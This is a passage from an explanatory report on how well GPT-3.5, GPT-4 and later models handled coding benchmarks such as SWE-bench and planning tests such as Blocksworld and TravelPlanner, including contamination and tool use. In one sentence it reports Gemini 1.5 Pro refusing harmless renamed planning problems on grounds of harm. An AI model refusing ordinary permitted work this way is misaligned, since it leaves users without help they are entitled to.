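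These results are hard to explain if GPT-4 only recalled solutions. It solved 78% of the new easy problems, close to its 76% on HumanEval+ and its 76% on easy LeetCode problems in OpenAI's report. Horace He's zero out of ten on Codeforces does not necessarily contradict this, because ten problems is a small sample and the site's easy problems may count as medium ones elsewhere. Jain and colleagues found Codeforces considerably harder than the other two sites and took only nine problems from it.

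Jain and colleagues did find steep falls in other models' scores. An open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September, just after its training data ended. The scores of GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, also fell at its cutoff. Harder problems probably didn't cause these falls, because GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 models showed no such fall over the same months. The falls were also largely confined to LeetCode, and scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly steady. Most likely, the older LeetCode problems were in the training data of DeepSeek's model and GPT-4o. Roberts and colleagues could not compare models this way because both of theirs had the same cutoff.

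Another warning sign is when a model does well on HumanEval but badly on other tests. A small DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ but 26.3% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. Many open models with extra training showed a similar gap, whereas OpenAI's models did about equally well on both. Memorisation probably raised GPT-4's scores on old contest problems, but it was also good at easy new ones. It did poorly on medium problems and almost always failed hard ones.

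### Fixing real software

A contest problem fits on a page and calls for one new program, but much of a programmer's work is changing large programs that other people wrote. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from that kind of work. They started with about 90,000 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They selected accepted changes that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests with and without each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

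The model receives the text of the issue, usually a bug report or feature request, and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. It has to write a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add. A patch succeeds only if the failing tests now pass and the tests that passed before still do. The projects average 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files, and the human fix changed an average of 33 lines in one or two files.

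No model in 2023 could take in that much code at once, so Jimenez and colleagues used a standard search method to select files that shared words with the issue. At one typical length limit, this search found none of the right files in almost half the tasks. They also tried giving the models the files that the human programmer had changed, and then only the parts of those files near the changes.

| Code given to the model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
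|---|---|---|
| Files found by search | 0.17% | 0.00% (June 2023 version, on a quarter of the tasks); 1.31% (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| Files that the human fix changed | 0.52% | 1.74% (on a quarter of the tasks) |
| Only the parts near the human changes | 1.09% | 3.40% |

Some of these failures had little to do with understanding the bug. When the files were found by search, GPT-4 wrote 573 patches, but only 85 were well enough formed to apply to the code. GPT-3.5 could accept only about 16,000 tokens, too few to hold the right files for 42% of the tasks. Still, GPT-4 failed more than 96% of the time even when it was given the relevant lines.

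The projects are public, so OpenAI may well have trained GPT-4 on older versions of their code, but GPT-4 solved too few tasks to show whether memory helped it. Given the right files, it solved 1.96% of the sampled tasks from before 2023 and none of the 61 from 2023. That difference would fit contamination, but a model with a true success rate of 2% would fail all 61 about 30% of the time. GPT-4 did best on tasks from 2022, solving 4 of 117, and those issues also postdate its training cutoff.

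### What tools did for GPT-4

Programmers usually write a fix in steps, running code as they go. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) let GPT-4 Turbo do the same. At each step, the model writes a short piece of reasoning and a command. A program runs the command and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. The model can find, read and edit files, run the code, and try again if something breaks.

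Yang and colleagues designed the commands for an LLM. The file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time. A search with more than 50 results returns only a message to narrow the query, and the editing command rejects changes that would break Python's syntax. Yang and colleagues compared this set-up with an ordinary Linux command line and with the earlier method of one prompt and one answer. SWE-bench Lite, in the table, is a subset of 300 tasks that are more self-contained.

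| GPT-4 Turbo's set-up | SWE-bench Lite | Full SWE-bench | Average cost per solved Lite task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, files found by search | 2.67% | 1.31% | $0.13 |
| Ordinary command line | 11.00% | not tested | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent | 18.00% | 12.47% | $1.67 |

An ordinary command line alone quadrupled the score on Lite, and the specially designed commands added seven more percentage points. Without the editing command, SWE-agent solved only 10.3% of the problems. A badly designed tool could also lower the score. When a search command showed its results one by one, GPT-4 Turbo tended to go through every match and use up its budget, and it solved 12.0%, against 15.7% with no special search command.

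Other developers' systems raised GPT-4's score further. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early search-based system to 28.3% with one called CodeR. The tools had no information about the bugs, so GPT-4 must have had more ability to fix software than the single-answer tests could show. Yang and colleagues ran their full comparison only on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-3.5 has no matching score, and its near-zero result is poor evidence of what it could have done with the same help.

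Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, concludes that the software around a model affects its score on this kind of test as much as the model's ability does. The SWE-bench website now has a separate "Bash Only" ranking that compares the language models themselves.

### SWE-bench Verified and its flaws

Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the failures. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 of the tasks, with three people reviewing each. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct solution. In one task, the hidden test required a warning whose exact wording was not in the issue. OpenAI dropped every task in which any reviewer saw a serious problem (68.3%) and chose 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

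GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% in the original SWE-bench. The new set contains more easy tasks, but OpenAI points out that success rates also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. The original benchmark had therefore understated models' ability to fix software, and GPT-4 had been tested on the same faulty tasks.

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, and OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 tries. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, had faulty tests or descriptions despite the earlier screening. They make up 16% of the benchmark, so if no model can solve them fairly, the highest legitimate score is about 84%, roughly three percentage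 points above the record.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which version of Django, a web framework, had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks over 15 turns each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced task text or human fixes from memory. Gemini needed only a task's ID. The experiment proves that these models had seen some of the tasks, but it did not measure how much this raised their scores.

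Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels that benchmark "Flawed". The benchmark's tasks are also fairly small, and most would take a human engineer less than an hour. OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. When it questioned models about Pro's tasks, they recalled fewer memorised details and no complete fix. According to Codesota's *SWE-bench*, a page that collects benchmark results, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored over 70% on Verified but only about 23% on Pro. Harder tasks could account for much of that drop, so its size doesn't show how much the models had memorised.

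Leading models have improved a good deal since then. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares the leading models of autumn 2026 on an Epoch AI index of software benchmarks, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 and GPT-6 Astra 164. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, reports that the new models helped the company's engineers move software to new systems in cases where this would otherwise have been infeasible.

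Testing on private code is one way to avoid contamination. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) used licensed code that businesses run and had never published. Claude Fable 5.1 came first, resolving 38.8% of its attempts. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so that figure could easily shift. The tasks include billing, tax calculations and changes across several services. Comparing the figure with GPT-4's 12.5% on SWE-bench does not show that progress has been slow.

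## Could GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 make valid plans on their own?

GPT-4 could sometimes make a valid plan without help, but the GPT-3.5 models rarely could. On small block-stacking problems, GPT-4 succeeded about a third of the time, while the GPT-3.5 models stayed below 10%. Planning therefore improved later than coding, where GPT-3.5 had already made large gains. GPT-4's success almost disappeared when researchers renamed the actions without changing the logic of the problems.

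### Plausible plans from GPT-3 and Codex

Some researchers had credited earlier models with planning ability. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 and Codex for plans for household tasks, such as getting a glass of milk. The prompt contained one example task with its steps, then the name of a new task. Ten people judged whether the steps would complete the new task. They accepted 78% of the plans from the full GPT-3 and 65% of those from the largest Codex, compared with 70% of plans written by people. The human writers were at a disadvantage because they had to choose from a fixed list of actions, but most of GPT-3's plans still looked sensible to the judges.

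Only 8% of GPT-3's plans and 18% of Codex's would run in VirtualHome, a simulated home that allows 42 kinds of action. Some plans failed only because of their wording, since the simulator has no action called "microwave the chocolate milk". Others failed because they broke a precondition, such as by taking milk from a closed fridge. Huang and colleagues then used a second language model to replace each step with the most similar of 47,522 permitted steps. With this change, 73% of GPT-3's plans would run, but the share that the judges accepted fell to 66%.

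GPT-3 and Codex had no information about the state of the home, so they could only describe how such a task usually goes. A model that has learned a familiar routine can repeat its steps in the usual order, but in other problems the order depends on the situation. Suppose blocks A, B and C are all on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. B has to go onto C first, because it can't be picked up once A is on top of it.

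### The Blocksworld and Logistics scores

Valmeekam and colleagues tested this kind of ordering and supplied the actions and their rules in the prompt. They used 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and the shortest solution to each takes 2 to 16 actions. Some prompts were in English and others in PDDL, with either one solved example or none. Each model had one attempt per problem, at a temperature of zero. They checked the plans with the validator VAL and counted an answer with no recognisable plan as a failure.

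The problems date from 2022, after GPT-4's training cutoff, so its training data probably did not include their solutions. The data very likely did include other Blocksworld problems, because the domain has been a standard example in planning research for decades.

In the second domain, Logistics, trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities. The table shows how many problems each model solved. "Instruct-GPT3.5" is the study's own label, presumably for text-davinci-003.

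| Problems and prompt | GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 | Instruct-GPT3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (600), English, one example | 6 | 41 | 54 | 37 | 206 |
| Blocksworld, English, no example | not tested | not tested | not tested | 8 | 210 |
| Blocksworld, PDDL, one example | not tested | not tested | not tested | 12 | 75 |
| Blocksworld, PDDL, no example | not tested | not tested | not tested | 12 | 106 |
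| Logistics (200), English, one example | not tested | 3 | 6 | 1 | 28 |
| Logistics, English, no example | not tested | not tested | not tested | 1 | 15 |

The improvement in planning on Blocksworld came mostly with GPT-4, not GPT-3.5. ChatGPT did no better than the two models just before it, and GPT-4 solved almost four times as many problems as the best of those three. Without an example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 problems and ChatGPT solved 8. The gap was much smaller on HumanEval, where text-davinci-003 scored within ten points of GPT-4.

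GPT-4 did much worse in PDDL than in English, although PDDL is more precise. It was evidently better at problems that resembled ordinary text. ChatGPT solved 37 problems with an example in the prompt and 8 without one. When Valmeekam and colleagues retested only the problems that text-davinci-002 had solved, using a different example in the prompt, the model's accuracy dropped sharply. They concluded that it was matching patterns in the example. Some drop was to be expected, though, because some of the original successes were probably lucky.

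One Logistics problem shows how an example could mislead GPT-4. In the example plan, an aeroplane flew to another city, picked up a package and brought it back. In the new problem, the aeroplane and both packages were in the same city, and the packages had to go to the other one. GPT-4's plan repeated the example's route, so the aeroplane left empty and the next step was to load packages that were not there. GPT-4 found a valid plan only after VAL had reported errors in five attempts. GPT-4 did not always copy the example, though. In another problem, the example began with a flight to fetch the package, but an aeroplane was already in the right place, and GPT-4 correctly left that flight out.

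### Training and human comparisons

Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on Blocksworld, using 800 solved problems for training and another 200 to monitor it, all separate from the test problems. The fine-tuned model solved 122 of the 600 test problems, or about 20%, compared with 1% before fine-tuning. This was more than three times ChatGPT's score. Valmeekam and colleagues call the effect limited, but it shows that part of GPT-3's original failure was due to a lack of suitable training, much as it had been with code.

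For a human baseline, 50 people recruited online each received one of the 600 problems, with the same rules and a solved example. Thirty-nine (78%) gave a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible. In a second group of 49 people working without help, 39 also succeeded. The first sample is small, but its margin of error of about 12 percentage points is much smaller than the 44-point gap between its success rate and GPT-4's 34%.

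Conditions were not quite equal for the human participants and GPT-4. Participants were advised to use pen and paper and received a bonus for a correct plan, whereas GPT-4 normally had to write the list of actions straight away. To give GPT-4 something like working space, Valmeekam and colleagues tried a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Their prompt made GPT-4 write out the state before and after each action and explain why the action was possible. This raised its score only from 206 to 214, but the format led GPT-4 forward one step at a time and gave it no procedure for going back and trying a different route.

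### What went wrong in GPT-4's plans

*PlanBench* breaks the problem down into related tasks. Valmeekam and colleagues gave these to text-davinci-002 and GPT-4, using English prompts and plain Blocksworld.

| Task | text-davinci-002 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Make a plan | 7% | 34% |
| Make the cheapest plan | 6% | 33% |
| Judge whether a plan works and, if not, name a fault | 12% | 59% |
| Give the state that results from a series of actions | 1% | 32% |
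| Make a new plan after an unexpected change | 7% | 48% |
| Solve a problem that needs only the first part of the example plan | 17% | 65% |
| Solve the example problem again with its goals in a different order | 78% | 77% |

Both models did best on the last task, where they could copy the answer from the prompt, and even there they failed more than a fifth of the time. GPT-4's score of 32% on predicting states is more informative, because that task requires no search for a plan. The actions are given and all of them are possible, so the model only has to apply the rules in turn. The scoring is strict, since one wrong fact makes the whole answer wrong, but the result suggests that GPT-4 had trouble keeping track of the blocks as well as choosing what to do with them.

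Valmeekam and colleagues also checked GPT-4's plans under easier rules. They first ignored delete effects, so that no action could undo anything, then preconditions, so that every action was always possible, and finally both. With both ignored, the order of actions doesn't matter, and a plan fails only if it never makes some part of the goal true. For example, a plan would fail if the goal was to have the orange block on the red one and it never stacked orange on red. About 39% of GPT-4's plans still failed under these rules.

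Many of GPT-4's plans lacked a plainly necessary action, so its errors were not just a matter of putting the right actions in the wrong order. About a third of its plans were valid with the English prompts. If the 39% also applies to those prompts, only around a quarter of the plans contained all the necessary results but broke the real rules. All the models kept to the actions listed in the prompt, so made-up actions were not the problem they had been in the household study.

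### The same problems with different names

The names in Blocksworld help a model a lot. Even someone who has never read the rules knows that a person has to take a block off a pile before using the one beneath it. To remove this help, Valmeekam and colleagues used a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but changes the words. "Unstack" becomes "feast", "put down" becomes "succumb", "pick up" becomes "attack" and "stack" becomes "overcome". A clear block has "province", a block on the table has "planet", and an empty hand is "harmony". A second version uses random strings of letters and digits. Drew McDermott, a planning researcher, had introduced such disguised domains in a 1998 competition to check that planning programs worked from the rules alone.

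Classical planners are unaffected by the change. The language models were not:

| Model and prompt (600 problems) | Plain names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, English, no example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4, English, one example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-4, English, writing out each state | 214 | 54 | not tested |
| GPT-4, PDDL, no example | 106 | 3 | not tested |
| GPT-4, PDDL, one example | 75 | 17 | not tested |
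| ChatGPT, English, one example | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Instruct-GPT3.5, English, one example | 54 | 4 | 5 |
| text-davinci-002, English, one example | 41 | 14 | 5 |
| GPT-3, English, one example | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The study's summary gives GPT-4 an average success rate of about 12%. That figure appears to include the renamed problems, so it understates how well GPT-4 did with ordinary names.

Valmeekam and colleagues argue that a model that reasons from the stated rules should do equally well whatever the names are. GPT-4 did not, so its successes must have come largely from patterns it had learned about blocks and stacking. One of its answers fits this account well. Block A is on B, D is on C, and the goal is to have C on A. With ordinary names, GPT-4 solved this very problem, though with two unnecessary steps. With misleading names, it gave this plan:

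| GPT-4's action | Meaning in Blocksworld | Result |
|---|---|---|
| feast A from B | unstack A from B | possible |
| succumb A | put down A | possible |
| attack D | pick up D from the table | impossible, because D is on C |
| overcome D from A | stack D on A | never reached |
| feast C from A | unstack C from A | never reached |

GPT-4's first four actions have the same names and order as those in the prompt's example, but it applied them to the wrong blocks. The fifth would take C off A, although the goal was to put C on A. With random names, GPT-4 again reproduced the example's four actions, which happened to be the right ones in the right order, but it again chose the wrong blocks.

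A later test by the same group supports their reading. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) added a translation of the strange names back into Blocksworld terms. GPT-4 translated well and could solve a third of the plain problems, so it should have improved a great deal if it could combine the two skills, but it solved only 10% of the renamed problems.

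### What else renaming could disturb

The new names may also have made the rules harder to read, regardless of GPT-4's planning ability. "Attack", "pain" and "harmony" have ordinary meanings that interfere with the rules. The random version avoids that problem, but a model has to copy strings such as 9big8ruzarkkquyu exactly and keep several of them apart. Some words may even have triggered safety training. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the misleading prompts on grounds of harm. ChatGPT usually replied that the problem could not be solved, so its zeros partly reflect a failure to offer any plan.

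The plain and renamed English prompts also differed in format. The plain version explains the rules in natural sentences ("I can only pick up or unstack one block at a time"), whereas the renamed version lists the facts that must be true before each action and the facts that become true or false after it. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) treats format as a separate variable and includes a plain Blocksworld set written in the same stiff template as the renamed one. However, format can't account for most of GPT-4's drop, because its score also fell from 106 to 3 on the PDDL prompts, which have the same form with either set of names.

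People's reasoning also depends on content. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared people with language models on logic problems, including the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Both did better when the puzzle had a realistic setting. Since people can reason despite this effect, a lower score on renamed problems is not enough to prove that GPT-4 cannot. The human baseline covered only the plain version of Blocksworld, so it is hard to say how large a drop is normal on the renamed one. Still, GPT-4 fell from 210 solved problems to one when the names changed, so very little of its ability was independent of them.

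*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) measured the effect of names alone. It gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model newer than GPT-4, the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, replacing a larger share of the names with meaningless ones each time. Qwen solved 27 problems with ordinary names and 16 with every name replaced. It always attempted a plan, and the additional failures came from malformed or impossible actions. Renaming thus makes problems harder for a language model even when the logic is identical, but the model may still solve some of them. These problems were mostly easier than those given to GPT-4, and Qwen was prompted to reason through the states, so its drop is not directly comparable with GPT-4's.

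Extra training on Blocksworld does not necessarily remove the dependence on names. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a language model fine-tuned for planning solved none of the renamed problems. Its answers used the original Blocksworld actions instead of the renamed ones, even when the prompt supplied the first step.

Pattern matching therefore describes most of what GPT-4 did on these problems well, as long as the term covers more than recalling stored answers. GPT-4 solved a third of a set of problems it had probably never seen, and it sometimes adapted an example sensibly. But it lacked a method that worked from the rules regardless of what the actions were called. Some later models do much better at this. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many problems in several renamed domains as in the originals.

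### Planning a trip

Blocksworld is artificial, and a model might do better at everyday planning. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days within the United States. A request might give the dates, the number of travellers, a budget and preferred kinds of food. The model has to choose the transport, restaurants, attractions and accommodation for each day from databases with about four million entries.

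A program then checks the plan against two groups of conditions. Eight are common sense, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice and staying at least the minimum number of nights a host requires. Up to five come from the traveller, including the budget and rules about rooms. The plan passes only if it meets every condition that applies. Graduate students wrote a valid plan for each request, which took about 12 minutes on average, so every request can be met. Xie and colleagues then reset each budget based on the cost of that plan, which left less money to spare.

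In the full version of the test, the model first has to find the information with search tools. GPT-4 Turbo passed 0.6% of the 1,000 test requests and GPT-3.5 Turbo passed none. Searching caused many of the failures. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes entered the wrong year, got no results and kept trying the same dates. It also collected too little information, noting an average of 0.7 flight searches for a three-day trip, while the human plans used two. It often filled the gaps with invented details.

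A simpler version tests planning alone by choosing the cities in advance and putting all the necessary information in the prompt:

| Result with all information supplied | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense conditions met, counted singly | 59.5% | 80.6% |
| Plans meeting all common-sense conditions | 2.7% | 15.2% |
| Traveller's conditions met, counted singly | 9.5% | 44.3% |
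| Plans meeting all the traveller's conditions | 4.4% | 23.1% |
| Plans meeting every condition | 0.6% | 4.4% |

The totals are low partly because each plan had to meet several conditions at once. If a model meets each of eight independent conditions 80.6% of the time, it will meet all eight about 18% of the time, close to GPT-4 Turbo's 15.2%. The final score of 4.4% therefore makes GPT-4 Turbo's plans look worse than they were, although a plan that exceeds the traveller's budget is still unusable.

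GPT-4 Turbo also followed some rules much more reliably than others. It never repeated an attraction and almost always chose a sensible route between cities, but it met the minimum-stay rule in only about a third of its plans and kept to the budget about as often. A model can avoid repeating a museum by checking the list when it adds one, but keeping to a budget means leaving enough money for later choices, which is much closer to the ordering problem in Blocksworld. A simple program that always picked the cheapest option met all the traveller's conditions in 31.8% of its plans, more than GPT-4 Turbo, but none of those plans also met all the common-sense conditions.

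Asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to reason step by step or to reflect on its errors made almost no difference, with final scores between 0.4% and 0.7%. GPT-4 Turbo's advantage on this test agrees with the Blocksworld results. Xie and colleagues did not test GPT-3, which could not take prompts that long, so *TravelPlanner* can't show how much either model improved on GPT-3.

Specialised systems now score highly on the original test. *TriFlow* (2025) divides the work into finding information, planning, and up to eight rounds of checking and revision. Using GPT-4o, it passed 91.1% of the 180 validation requests, whereas GPT-4 Turbo had scored 4.4% even when given all the information. Much of that gain probably comes from the surrounding software. Models prompted directly have improved too. Wizwand's results page, *Planning on TravelPlanner (Pass@1)*, listed GPT-5-Chat at 38.7% in April 2026, though its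 measure may differ from the original pass rate.

In *TREK* (July 2026), a newer and broader test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did best, but it produced a fully workable plan for only 46.2% of the 533 trips that were possible. It recognised 97% of the impossible ones, and 86.3% of its plans were physically feasible. The main difficulty was meeting all of a traveller's stated and implied wishes at once, which it did in 50.7% of cases.

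## Did GPT-4 plan better when given a checker or asked to write a program?

GPT-4 planned better with a checker or when asked to write a program on most of the problems researchers tried. It corrected most of its failed Blocksworld plans after a validator pointed out the errors, and in five of seven other planning domains it could usually write one short program that solved every problem in the domain. GPT-3.5 did much worse wherever researchers compared the two. In some setups, though, a classical planner did the planning and GPT-4 only prepared its input. GPT-4 also still depended heavily on familiar names.

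### Sending the errors back

Backprompting means sending a checker's error report back to the model and asking for a new attempt. Valmeekam and colleagues did this with the validator VAL, stopping when VAL accepted a plan or after 15 rounds. They used only problems GPT-4 had already failed, 50 from each domain.

| Domain | Solved with feedback | Average rounds for solved problems |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 41 of 50 (82%) | 3.7 |
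| Logistics | 35 of 50 (70%) | 3.3 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 5 of 50 (10%) | 7.0 |

GPT-4 solved 34% of the Blocksworld problems at the first attempt. If feedback enabled it to solve 82% of the rest, its total would be about 88%, higher than the human participants' 78%, which they achieved without a validator.

GPT-4 does the planning in this loop. VAL can identify the precondition that failed, but it doesn't search for a plan or choose actions. Its reports point GPT-4 to the error, and each round also gives GPT-4 another try. The published scores don't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the extra tries, which alone can help a great deal, as they did on HumanEval.

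An automatic checker avoids one problem with human feedback, which is that a person who keeps correcting a model's plan may give away the answer and so end up doing the planning. Something similar happened with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements of the person asking.

VAL also keeps track of the state, which GPT-4 did badly. *What's the Plan?* (Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor, 2024) tested this skill separately in five planning domains. GPT-4 Turbo gave the correct state after a series of actions 69% of the time. It picked the one possible action out of four 71% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The models' typical mistakes included putting an object in two places at once, such as a ball both in the robot's gripper and in a room. Hirsch and colleagues then built a planner in which ordinary software supplies the state and the possible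 actions, and a small, specially trained language model only ranks those actions for a search program. This planner outperformed earlier planners based on LLMs.

### Ruling out a faulty opening

*Neuro Symbolic Reasoning for Planning* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2023) used a different checker, Z3, a solver that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together. When a plan fails, Z3 finds the opening part that already breaks the rules, and the model's next prompt excludes every plan that starts that way.

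In their six-block example, b4 is on b1, which is on b6, and b2 is on b3. Block b5 stands alone. The goal is to have b1 on b2, b5 on b3 and b6 on b4.

| Step | Rejected plan | Accepted plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack b4 from b1 | unstack b4 from b1 |
| 2 | put down b4 | put down b4 |
| 3 | unstack b1 from b6 | unstack b1 from b6 |
| 4 | put down b1 | put down b1 |
| 5 | pick up b2 | unstack b2 from b3 |
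| 6 | stack b2 on b3 | put down b2 |
| 7 | pick up b1 | pick up b5 |
| 8 | stack b1 on b2 | stack b5 on b3 |
| 9 | pick up b5 | pick up b6 |
| 10 | stack b5 on b3 | stack b6 on b4 |
| 11 | pick up b6 | pick up b1 |
| 12 | stack b6 on b4 | stack b1 on b2 |

The rejected plan fails at step 5, where it treats b2 as if it were on the table. Z3 therefore returned the first five steps as a faulty start to the plan. Correcting step 5 alone would not have fixed the plan, because step 6 puts b2 back on b3, where b5 has to go. As with VAL, the checker only identified the error, and the model worked out for itself that b2 belonged on the table for the time being.

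Jha and colleagues gave the models 20 random problems of each size:

| Model | 3 blocks | 4 blocks | 5 blocks | 6 blocks | 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 19 | 11 | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12 | 4 | 6 | 1 | not tested |

Of the older models, Davinci, Curie and Babbage each solved two of the problems with three blocks, and Ada solved none. These are the names of GPT-3 models, from largest to smallest, but Jha and colleagues do not specify the version, so "Davinci" could also be a GPT-3.5 model. The charts count up to ten trials per problem, so the models apparently received feedback in all these tests. Without scores for a single attempt, nobody can tell how much Z3 helped.

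Twenty problems is a small sample. GPT-3.5 Turbo probably solved more five-block than four-block problems by luck, and GPT-4's two successes with ten blocks are compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 32%. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo with three blocks is less likely to be luck, since a gap that wide would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. GPT-4's drop from 19 problems solved to 2 is also far too large to be luck. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways and ten blocks in almost 59 million, so with ten blocks, ruling out one bad opening at a time still leaves a great many possibilities to explore.

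The test may also have made GPT-4 look worse than it was. In one of the two solved examples in the prompt, the hand stacks b6 on b5 and then picks up b5 from underneath it, which the rules forbid. A language model also wrote Z3's rules, by translating them from English. The pick-up rule printed in *Neuro Symbolic Reasoning for Planning* mistakenly puts the words "for all other blocks" in a setting that Z3 treats as a hint for its search and not as a condition. Taken literally, the rule says that no block may leave the table, including the one the hand is picking up. The program that produced the results presumably used a different version, but the mistake illustrates a general weakness of these loops, which is that a checker guarantees only that a plan obeys the rules it was given, even if those rules are wrong.

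### Repairing GPT-4's drafts

Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a classical planner that starts from a draft and removes its flaws one by one until the plan is valid. LPG can start from any draft, including an empty one, so they could measure how much GPT-4's drafts helped. The table gives the average number of search steps LPG needed.

| Domain | Empty draft | Random draft | GPT-4's draft |
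|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 15.8 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Logistics | 77.5 | 144.4 | 51.3 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 15.8 | 20.5 | 16.1 |

LPG does the planning here. It solved the problems without GPT-4, and every plan it produced was valid whatever it started from. GPT-4's drafts only shortened the search, by 44% in Blocksworld and 34% in Logistics. In Mystery Blocksworld, they were no better than starting without a draft. Drafts from text-davinci-002 hardly helped even with the ordinary names, and the search still took 14.5 steps.

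Much of the Blocksworld saving may come from drafts that needed no repair. About a third of GPT-4's plans were already valid. If LPG accepted those without any search, the faulty ones took about 13.5 search steps on average, not far below the 15.8 for an empty draft. But the problems GPT-4 failed were probably harder than average, so its faulty drafts may have helped more than that comparison suggests. The finished plans were longer, at 10.8 actions compared with 8.5 from an empty draft, because LPG kept some of GPT-4's unnecessary actions.

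GPT-4's drafts helped people less. In a related experiment, 48 people worked on a Blocksworld problem with GPT-4's plan as a suggestion, and 49 worked without one. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, time or mental effort. Three people accepted a wrong suggestion, and two of them submitted it as their answer.

### GPT-4 as a translator

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) takes the planning away from GPT-4 completely. An expert writes the rules of a domain in PDDL once. For each new problem, GPT-4 receives a description in English, along with one example description and its PDDL version, and writes the new problem's starting state and goal in PDDL. The classical planner Fast Downward then searches for a plan, which GPT-4 translates into English.

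A five-block problem shows the difference. The blocks start in a single tower, with b5 at the top, then b3, b4, b2 and b1. The goal is to have b3 on b5, b1 on b2 and b4 on b1. GPT-4 on its own began well by putting b5 on the table, b3 on b5 and b4 on the table. Then it moved b2 onto b5, which already had b3 on it. Fast Downward's plan was the same except that it put b2 on the table. GPT-4 got only one of the six moves wrong, but that made its plan useless.

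The table shows the share of problems in each domain, out of 20, that were solved with a valid plan. In both columns, GPT-4 had an example in the prompt.

| Domain | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with Fast Downward |
|---|---|---|
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 0% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 30% | 90% |
| Floortile (painting patterns on a floor) | 0% | 0% |
| Grippers (carrying objects between rooms) | 50% | 100% |
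| Storage (moving crates with hoists) | 25% | 85% |
| Termes (building towers) | 0% | 20% |
| Tyreworld (changing flat tyres) | 15% | 90% |

GPT-4 solved 24 of the 140 problems alone and 97 with the planner. Most of the remaining failures came from faulty translations. In Floortile, for instance, GPT-4 left out which tiles were next to each other, so the robots could not move. Without the example in the prompt, GPT-4 used terms that were not in the domain file, and the success rate fell to zero in all seven domains.

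Fast Downward's guarantee applies to the problem in the PDDL file, not to the original request. If GPT-4 omitted a goal from the file, the planner could return a plan that was correct for the file but didn't meet the full request, and neither Fast Downward nor VAL would detect the omission.

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4 guide the search, using a method called Tree of Thoughts. GPT-4 lists the possible next actions, rates each partial plan and extends the best ones. It solved 5% of the Blocksworld problems, fewer than when it wrote a plan directly. Its ratings were reasonable, but it often failed to identify when a plan had reached the goal, and the many separate calls to GPT-4 usually used up the 200-second limit.

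These results reveal little about GPT-4's own planning ability, but they show how useful it could be. Few people can write PDDL, and GPT-4 let the others use a planner without learning it. On a real household robot, the combined system planned to throw away a soup can on the way to the pantry with a mustard bottle. GPT-4 alone sent the robot to the pantry first and then back for the can, giving a plan cost of 31 instead of 22.

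### One program for a whole domain

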